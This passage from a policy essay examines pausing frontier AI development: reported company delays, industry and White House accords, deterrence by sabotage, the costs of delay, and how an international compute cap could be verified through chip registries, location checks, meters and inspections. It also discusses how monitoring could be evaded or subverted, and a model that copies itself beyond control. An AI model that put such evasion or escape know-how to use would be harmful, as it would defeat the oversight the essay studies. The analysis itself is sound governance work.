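The November delay is the best candidate for a case where a developer gave up progress without an incident prompting it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. After a review inside the company, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week halt would give up as much progress as a twelve-week halt in 2025. But Anthropic has delayed only the first stage of training for one model, so the loss is probably smaller.

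Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. A one-day price change can have many causes, and Anthropic coupled the announcement with a call for laws that would also slow its competitors. Still, the rise counts against the assumption that shareholders will always force a public company to rush.

### Asking for common rules

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or halt it for a while. OpenAI argued that week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By August both companies had signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Axios notes that "pacing" was the blander term and that neither company was stopping.

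Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Critics asked whether tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards.

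On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It might help developers trust one another more, but a company could do everything it covers without slowing down.

Anthropic's November proposals offer evidence of how competition limits voluntary restraint. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day wait. The difference roughly shows how much longer the company would wait if its competitors had to do the same.

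Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In the race game, that concern corresponds to a very low u, which makes rushing attractive even against a rival that holds back. He hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Competition for staff could plausibly spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up six weeks of its lead. Amodei also admits that the effect is strongest when Anthropic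 is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

OpenAI published its own proposals within hours of his. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each new capability threshold. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. This is the stag hunter's problem of not knowing whether others will cooperate, which shared standards are meant to solve.

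OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and it has published its own progress on that measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check them either, because they come from the company's internal code. Progress figures also show competitors how far behind they are, but not how carefully anyone is working. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right, knowing the size of the gap could encourage competitors to cut corners.

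### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage, not voluntary pauses, to restrain governments. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI would threaten every other state, whether or not it kept control of its system. Its rivals would therefore have reason to wreck the project, by covertly degrading training runs or, at the extreme, bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

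Sabotage could deter countries that the stag hunt can't restrain. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability k, returns both countries to the position they would have had under shared restraint, and costs the country that rushed a further 0.1. If G is what that country would gain by rushing against a restrained rival, rushing is worthwhile only when

(1 − k) × G > k × 0.1

A country that sees no value in its rival's order (u = 0) gains 0.05 by rushing, so a one-in-three chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. A country that doubts the danger altogether and puts the value of its rival's order at 0.5 gains 0.25 by rushing, so the chance of successful sabotage must be about 71 percent to deter it. Such a country can be deterred without believing in the risk of extinction, but only if it believes the sabotage would probably work.

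Carlsmith considers such a system dangerously unstable at first sight, because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects against sabotage. If k fell from 75 to 50 percent, the doubting country in the example would start to rush. He does see an important advantage in that the threat arises from existing rivalries, without negotiation. But the more a system of restraint relies on force, the greater the risk of war between major powers.

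Timing is another weakness, because sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, has to come before the rival's system is finished. Somebody must therefore recognise the dangerous project while it still looks like an ordinary commercial training run. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. They class setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear definition or test of success, though they consider preparing the cyberattacks a tame one.

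### What delay costs

If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, then even during a pause that everyone observed, people would die who might otherwise have lived much longer. In 2026 Bostrom weighed these deaths against the risk from AI, considering only people now alive. According to Carlsmith's summary, he concludes that a slowdown generally benefits them only if it is fairly short, perhaps a few years at most once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. A high initial risk from AI, even 99 percent, doesn't by itself justify a longer wait, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls during the delay.

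In the simplest version of the argument, let p be the risk that superintelligence kills everyone and m the yearly risk of dying from something else that safe superintelligence would have prevented. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than about

m × (1 − p)

The factor 1 − p appears because people who die while waiting lose a long future only if AI would have gone well.

Carlsmith puts m, the yearly risk of death from causes other than AI, at 0.75 percent, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. For civilisation as a whole, he uses 0.1 percent, a rough yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On these figures, delay is worth continuing while it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom uses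 2.5 percent for m, assuming that people have 40 years left on average.

To see how much this matters, suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and halves with every two years of delay.

| Yearly background risk | Best length of delay |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, for people now alive) | 3 years |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, for people now alive) | 6.5 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, for civilisation) | 12 years |

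Carlsmith's 0.75 percent seems the better figure for short delays, because it is based on actual annual deaths. Bostrom's figure would be right if everyone faced the same risk of death every year, but most people are young and unlikely to die soon. The death rate among people now alive would rise towards Bostrom's figure over several decades and then pass it.

On these assumptions, a six-week pause that every developer kept would lower the risk from AI by about 0.8 percentage points, while the harm from delaying AI's benefits would be equivalent to less than 0.3 points, even on Bostrom's figure. That harm is still substantial in absolute terms, because about 7 million people die in six weeks. But if one company paused while others continued, the pause would reduce the risk far less, and would probably delay the benefits less too.

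The background risk could also change during a long delay, since better but still limited AI might help people prevent pandemics or start them. Carlsmith thinks a world that could coordinate perfectly would restrain superintelligence for several years, but he criticises advocates who would end a pause only after a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement among experts. Under the model, going ahead is better once another year of research would lower the danger from AI by less than the world risks by waiting, even though some of that danger remains.

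## Checking and enforcing a cap between states

A country willing to hold back if its rival does the same still has to find out what the rival is doing. A compute cap between states that distrust each other therefore depends on verification, which means checking that each side is keeping the agreement. Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around this problem, and Barnett uses the treaty as his model in *The Closing Window*. Under the treaty, states would count AI chips at the factory, gather them in declared data centres, check what the chips run, restrict some research, and inspect one another.

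### Counting and locating chips

New chips are fairly easy to count. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, according to Ansari, so inspectors could register each AI chip before it left the factory. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. He puts a chip registry on the second step, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

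Chips can also prove roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server can be at most

c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time between challenge and answer. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Versions built into the hardware to resist tampering still need research, and the owners of older chips could simply refuse to install the software.

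Chips sold before the treaty are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies search for them using sales records, electricity data, inspections and informants. They don't think registering new chips and waiting for the old ones to become a small share of the total would be enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 1 percent of the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 were in one hidden building and were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit for a single run, in about eight days. They would draw about two megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory, so electricity records alone would probably not expose them.

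The treaty would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored data centre. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Three servers in one building with eight H100s each would be covered. Most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centres, which makes monitoring easier. Barnett worries more about military sites that governments may refuse to open, and about governments that stockpile chips because they expect a ban.

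### Checking what the chips run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, divides this part of the task into four questions.

1. Did the declared work happen as declared?
2. Does the declared work comply with the rules?
3. Do the declared data centres also do undeclared work?
4. Does anyone have undeclared data centres?

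A state that wants to cheat will exploit the question that inspectors are worst at answering. If they would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 40 percent of the time, the state will hide a data centre, and its chance of being caught will be only 40 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which would address all four questions.

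| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Basic versions exist, but a state that owns the chips might defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | Needs development; could fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs development; could fit existing chips |
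| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | In use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Sampling reduces how much training inspectors have to repeat. A developer would save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and inspectors would pick some intervals at random and repeat the training between one copy and the next. If the developer had falsified the records for 5 percent of the intervals, checking 60 would expose at least one 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Nobody has yet proved such methods secure against a developer who designs the data and code to evade them.

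Repeating a declared run can't reveal a secret one on the same chips. To detect a secret run, inspectors would estimate how much work a data centre could have done, partly from its power use, and compare the result with the declared total. A small error in the estimate is enough to hide a violation. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 percent equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

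The treaty is also stricter than the rules Baker and colleagues had in mind. They consider how to monitor thousands of chips running for several months. At full speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in two months, ten times the treaty's limit. A verification system could therefore meet their standard and still miss runs that the treaty forbids.

Software can already tell training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their training. A meter inside each chip could count operations directly. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's basic software. Nobody has built even a working prototype of a secure meter. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take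 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into enough chips. If work began in January 2027, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. He thinks that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more hopeful view, control of the chip supply may be too weak to impose such devices.

A meter doesn't have to be impossible to defeat, because even a state with excellent laboratories would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A more serious threat, according to Ansari, is that a state might plant a flaw at the design stage or the factory, which would affect every chip produced. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect such a flaw in the other's chips.

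Until trustworthy devices exist, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. If states didn't trust even that, Barnett says, they could switch the chips off and let their rivals confirm they were off. A shutdown is much easier to verify, but people would lose the use of existing models, which the treaty is meant to preserve.

### Inspectors, researchers and enforcement

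Inspectors would also look for forbidden research. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. Otherwise the treaty relies on interviews, informants and spies, which are more likely to expose large projects. If each participant has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing a project in a given year, a project with 1,000 people has an 86 percent chance of being exposed that year, and one with 30 people has a 6 percent chance.

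A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the treaty. Its decisions, including whether to approve challenge inspections of sites under suspicion, would require consensus. Read on its own, the article that sets this out would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty partly makes up for this by supporting each country's independent intelligence gathering, including by satellite.

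Evidence of a violation will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state first ask for an explanation, then move to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties if its doubts remain. The draft treaty makes prosecution simpler by treating any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent. The treaty's penalties begin with diplomacy and sanctions and extend to disrupting the offending project. States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips.

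An open violation could be over before sanctions had any effect. A country with 200,000 H100s in declared data centres could expel the inspectors and perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments had instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using today's AI. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres where rivals can easily attack them. This would make the threat of enforcement more credible but also give both sides targets in a crisis.

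### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett asks how governments that don't want restrictions today could lose the ability to impose them later. He identifies fifteen pathways in four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Owners subvert the monitoring |
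| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Training spreads across small clusters; research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run and copy itself without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public supports its development; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter violations |

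Barnett judges five to be almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. His institute advocates the kind of halt he describes, so one might expect him to stress the danger of waiting. But his harshest ratings are among the easiest to defend, because governments can't recall a published method or a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Barnett lists eight pathways that could directly lead someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. He calls two of them, subverted monitoring and refused inspections, reversible, but they can still do permanent damage. A government can repair a faulty monitor, but it can't undo the training that took place before it found the fault.

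He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable for modest measures such as recording where chips go, but the same uncertainty also makes it harder to show that the sacrifice of a halt is necessary yet.

### Why states can't prove they have deleted a model

Monitoring large data centres can prevent a training run, but a state can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a finished model. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If even one copy out of 1,000 survived, the model would be as usable as before.

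Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem. Records made during training could list every copy the developer saved, but he points out that even tamper-proof records could miss weights that somebody extracted by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer could extract weights this way more easily than a thief because it already has the machines.

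Inspectors who had to control inference for this reason would start with the company that developed the dangerous model and keep checking that nobody was removing the weights, but by then it might be too late. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can automate much of AI research, or if somebody could modify it to do that or to cause catastrophic harm directly. On this view, a government that waits until a model can do catastrophic harm by itself would have missed the time when watching large data centres was enough.

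Recovering control would be hardest if a model could obtain computers and copy itself to them. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and a shutdown of the global internet. Even these might fail because some data centres have shielding.

### Secret research and permission to continue

Carlsmith sees two particular difficulties for an agreement between rivals. Secret research on algorithms leaves little to inspect, and a small state programme could use whatever computing had escaped monitoring. As the programme's algorithms improved, its hidden chips would become more dangerous even if the state added no more.

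The other difficulty arises when a country wants permission to continue. A national regulator could review a company's safety case without revealing its methods to competitors, but an international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted with their most valuable secrets. If an American safety case described a better training method and one reviewer secretly worked for China, that reviewer could pass the method to a hidden Chinese project. Approving a safe project in one country could therefore speed up unsafe development elsewhere and shorten the time the agreement was meant to provide.

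Countries could avoid the leak by sharing everything, but the leader would have to give up its advantage and would regret that if the agreement collapsed. They could also avoid it by approving nothing, but Carlsmith thinks this would make an agreement less attractive to join and defeat part of its purpose, because he wants researchers to use the delay to test safety methods on real systems.

Confidential computing might partly solve the problem. It lets one party run an agreed test on another's encrypted model and learn only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. According to Ansari, however, Nvidia's version on the H100 doesn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips. A fixed test is also better suited to checking whether a model can design a known pathogen than to assessing an argument that a new training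 method is safe. To assess such an argument, experts would probably have to read about the method and ask questions, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that human testers make secrets harder to protect.

Carlsmith estimates that a compute-based agreement could hold for at least a few years, because AI now needs a huge amount of compute and few companies supply it. He doubts that it would last for decades, not only because of secret research but also because many actors could eventually build dangerous AI and new leaders might withdraw. Withdrawal alone could end the agreement. If each of two essential powers had a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the agreement would have a 74 percent chance of surviving three years and a 5 percent chance of surviving thirty.

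Baker and colleagues also think that keeping a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely is probably unviable. They would use verification mainly to ensure that people understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving safety problems. But they concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, so both groups could support the same treaty at first.

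### Surveillance and concentrated power

Carlsmith's worry about surveillance applies much more to searching for secret research than to monitoring compute. Registering chips and inspecting large data centres would mainly affect a few companies, while tracking researchers would affect thousands of people who had done nothing wrong and might restrict what they published and where they worked.

Enforcement could also concentrate power. Hardware that lets a regulator disable chips remotely would give the countries that control it power over other countries' economies. Ansari thinks many states would find that unacceptable, whatever its technical merits. One proposal would require the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked out the design. The draft treaty's council has a similar problem, since other countries would accept its limits without a vote. The council could later admit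 more members, however. Carlsmith is most worried about arrangements in which one country or coalition merges all AI development into a single project, or uses military dominance to stop everyone else.

Scher and colleagues reply that unrestrained development is the greater threat to freedom. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance.

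Their reply depends on somebody being able to control a superintelligence, and they don't expect developers to learn how in time. If they are right about that, the ten people would not be in control either, and the case for the treaty rests on preventing extinction. The comparison is more persuasive to readers who think superintelligence is near and controllable. Those who think it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant concentration of power. Carlsmith thinks a delay could give societies time to build checks on those who control AI, but could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states.

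Some safeguards would reduce the danger of abuse. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness, and making powers expire unless governments renew them. Baker and colleagues would monitor only large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any use of the monitoring technology for enforcement. These measures suit inspections of data centres better than searches for secret research, which could be done on a small computer.

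### First steps

Barnett recommends measures that would preserve the option of a cap without imposing one. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips, pay for research on monitoring, and make developers report their models' capabilities. The United States and China could also start exchanging information about their data centres and progress.

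The two countries took a small step in this direction in September 2026. After President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November, Axios reported. China called it simply an AI dialogue in its statement. Scher and colleagues' staged version of their treaty also starts with transparency and building confidence. But the cap would depend on foreign inspectors getting into data centres, and a government can report incidents without letting them in.

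## What nuclear, chemical and biological limits show

International inspectors have visited nuclear plants since the 1960s and chemical plants since 1997, but no treaty gives them the right to enter a biological laboratory. Much of the difference comes from the materials. A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which it can't mine. The ingredients of nerve gas are mostly industrial chemicals, and a large culture of anthrax bacteria can grow from one small vial.

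### Why a nuclear bomb needs conspicuous plants

A nuclear explosive requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by a difference in mass of about 1 percent, repeating the process many times. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, which is so radioactive after use that workers have to extract the plutonium by remote control.

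The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so a 25-megawatt reactor takes about 320 days to make 8 kilograms. The reactor gives off heat all that time, which makes it hard to hide.

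Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste takes

P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

units, where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)), and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the waste still contains 0.3 percent, one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,400 units.

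| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 3,500 kg | 0% |
| 4.5% (power-station fuel) | 560 kg | 65% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 97% |
| 90% (typical for weapons) | 28 kg | 100% |

A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel can legally do about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Inspectors know which plants to watch but still have to find out what the owners are doing inside. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites an American official who said in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear plants by their own means but usually couldn't tell what went on in them without inspection.

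### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, and India, which had tested a device in 1974. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) now counts nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

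The difference between Kennedy's 25 nuclear states and today's nine doesn't measure what treaties achieved, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to dwell on what might happen "unless we are successful". Countries that pursued or considered nuclear weapons and then stopped are better evidence. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If that count includes today's nine nuclear states, 22 to 29 programmes ended without a lasting arsenal.

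| Country | How far it got | What contributed to its giving up |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, dismantled by 1991 | Its wars in the region ended and its political system was about to change |
| Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan | Thousands of Soviet warheads on their soil, gone by 1996 | Security assurances, money and pressure from Washington and Moscow |
| Sweden | Advanced research and bomb design | Cost, opposition at home and a weaker military case |
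| South Korea, Taiwan | Secret programmes in the 1970s, and in Taiwan's case the 1980s too | American threats to withdraw support |
| Argentina, Brazil | Enrichment plants | Civilian governments, which agreed to inspect each other in 1991 |
| Iraq | Secret enrichment | Defeat in 1991, then inspectors with sweeping powers |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts and a weapon design from a Pakistani network | An intercepted shipment in 2003 and the prospect of relief from sanctions |

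The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids all other members from acquiring any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Countries determined enough to accept poverty or isolation could thus still acquire nuclear weapons, but few have.

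### Guarantees, inspection and force

The incentive to build a bomb was strongest for a country with a dangerous neighbour and no protector. An American promise to defend such a country weakened that incentive, and Washington could threaten to withdraw the promise if the country pursued a bomb. South Korea feared an attack from the North in the 1970s, but building a few bombs would have left it less safe if American troops had withdrawn in response.

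Later events have made such bargains harder to repeat. Ukraine received assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in 1994, and Russia invaded it anyway. Ukraine never controlled the launch codes of the warheads it gave up, so nobody knows whether keeping them would have prevented the invasion, but other governments may overlook this. In Libya, rebels supported by NATO aircraft killed the country's ruler in 2011. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes America's relations with its allies as fraying. SIPRI reports that several European states want nuclear protection from France and Britain to supplement the American guarantee.

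Inspection works partly because countries that comply benefit from it. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack, according to Vaynman and Volpe.

Early IAEA inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre while Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme, some of it there. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol. States that accept it declare more about their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for stray particles of enriched uranium.

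Governments have had to make major repairs to the nuclear regime, although they haven't had to rebuild it every few years, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries agreed on common restrictions. The additional protocol followed the discoveries in Iraq. Each repair came after a country had found a way round the old rules. The regime could survive these delays because a bomb programme takes years and the first one to succeed doesn't end the world.

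Using force to stop weapons programmes has had mixed results. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly put more effort into uranium enrichment. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and no sign of a revived programme has come to light. Syria had one reactor, apparently built with a great deal of North Korean help, and would have found it hard to start again.

### What centrifuges changed

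The first American plant to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, at Oak Ridge, occupied a U-shaped building about half a mile long. Diffusion forces uranium gas through thousands of barriers and uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit. A modern centrifuge, which separates the gas by spinning it, uses about 50. Producing one significant quantity a year therefore takes about 1.5 megawatts of continuous power with diffusion but only about 31 kilowatts with centrifuges, roughly the average consumption of a few dozen homes.

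Centrifuges can be hidden in ordinary-looking halls or under mountains. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed another, inside a mountain near Qom, in 2009. The next year North Korea showed a visiting American scientist about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a site under satellite surveillance for decades. Secret plants still need special steels, pumps and electronics, and spies have often traced the purchases.

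Centrifuges are the nearest nuclear equivalent of algorithmic progress in AI, but they changed only the enrichment plant. A bomb still needs about as much uranium-235 as it did in 1970, so for a closer parallel Toner had to invent a history in which that amount kept shrinking. Even so, centrifuges made enrichment plants harder to find by shrinking them from giant buildings to warehouses.

### Where the treaties stood in late 2026

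Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not been back to them. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, which draws on an Associated Press report, puts Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium at 441 kilograms. That is enough for ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities", each containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (441 × 0.6 / 25 ≈ 10.6). In theory, 1,000 centrifuges that each do five separative work units a year could finish enriching one significant quantity in about ten days. The IAEA's goal is to check such material every month. The agency also told member states that it doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant contains nuclear material.

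The attacks destroyed equipment but left outsiders knowing far less about what remains. Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further strikes. However, The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume inspections when conditions allow. Force and inspection can support each other if a state expects an attack only when it cheats, but a state that expects an attack either way has little reason to show inspectors where its uranium is.

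Iran may also leave the NPT. The IAEA's board voted on 9 September to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, and on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of membership, as 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) report in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*. Later that month, bills to withdraw were before parliament, according to Церковный (2026) in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*. The foreign minister had said on 1 November that Iran remained a member. But Khatiri (2026) finds in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* that support for withdrawal extends well beyond the hardliners, one group of whom argued that recent wars had proved that Iran needed a nuclear deterrent.

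New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI estimates that the world has 12,187 warheads and expects the total to start rising after decades of decline. The number of nuclear states has stayed low for a long time, but the conditions that kept it low are getting worse.

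### Chemical weapons

A chemical weapons plant looks much like a pesticide plant and uses some of the same ingredients, so chemical weapons have no bottleneck as narrow as enriched uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, still has the most ambitious inspections of any disarmament treaty. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Members declare the plants that make or use these chemicals, and inspectors visit a sample. Nearly 5,000 sites are eligible, and inspectors carry out about 240 industrial inspections a year. That averages one visit per site every twenty years, though they visit the riskiest plants more often.

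Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The accused state can shield unrelated secrets but can't refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it, whereas under the consensus rule in MIRI's draft AI treaty, a single objection would be enough to block an inspection. Yet no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. Governments may have feared retaliatory requests, or an inspection that found nothing and cleared a guilty state.

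The Chemical Weapons Convention did achieve physical disarmament. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly held by Russia and the United States, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last of the declared stock.

States may not declare all their chemical weapons, however. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb it. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but UN and treaty investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. After the government fell in December 2024, inspectors said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme. Russia, which finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, has been the main suspect in two poisonings with Novichok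 nerve agents, in England in 2018 and in Siberia in 2020, but denies responsibility for both.

Most large armies had little incentive to keep chemical weapons. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive them, the wind can carry them back to the attacker, and explosives are usually more useful. Syria's government had a stronger incentive because it was fighting people without masks in towns it couldn't easily retake, and it broke the rules repeatedly. The convention also binds only states. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built its own chemical plant and killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

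### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

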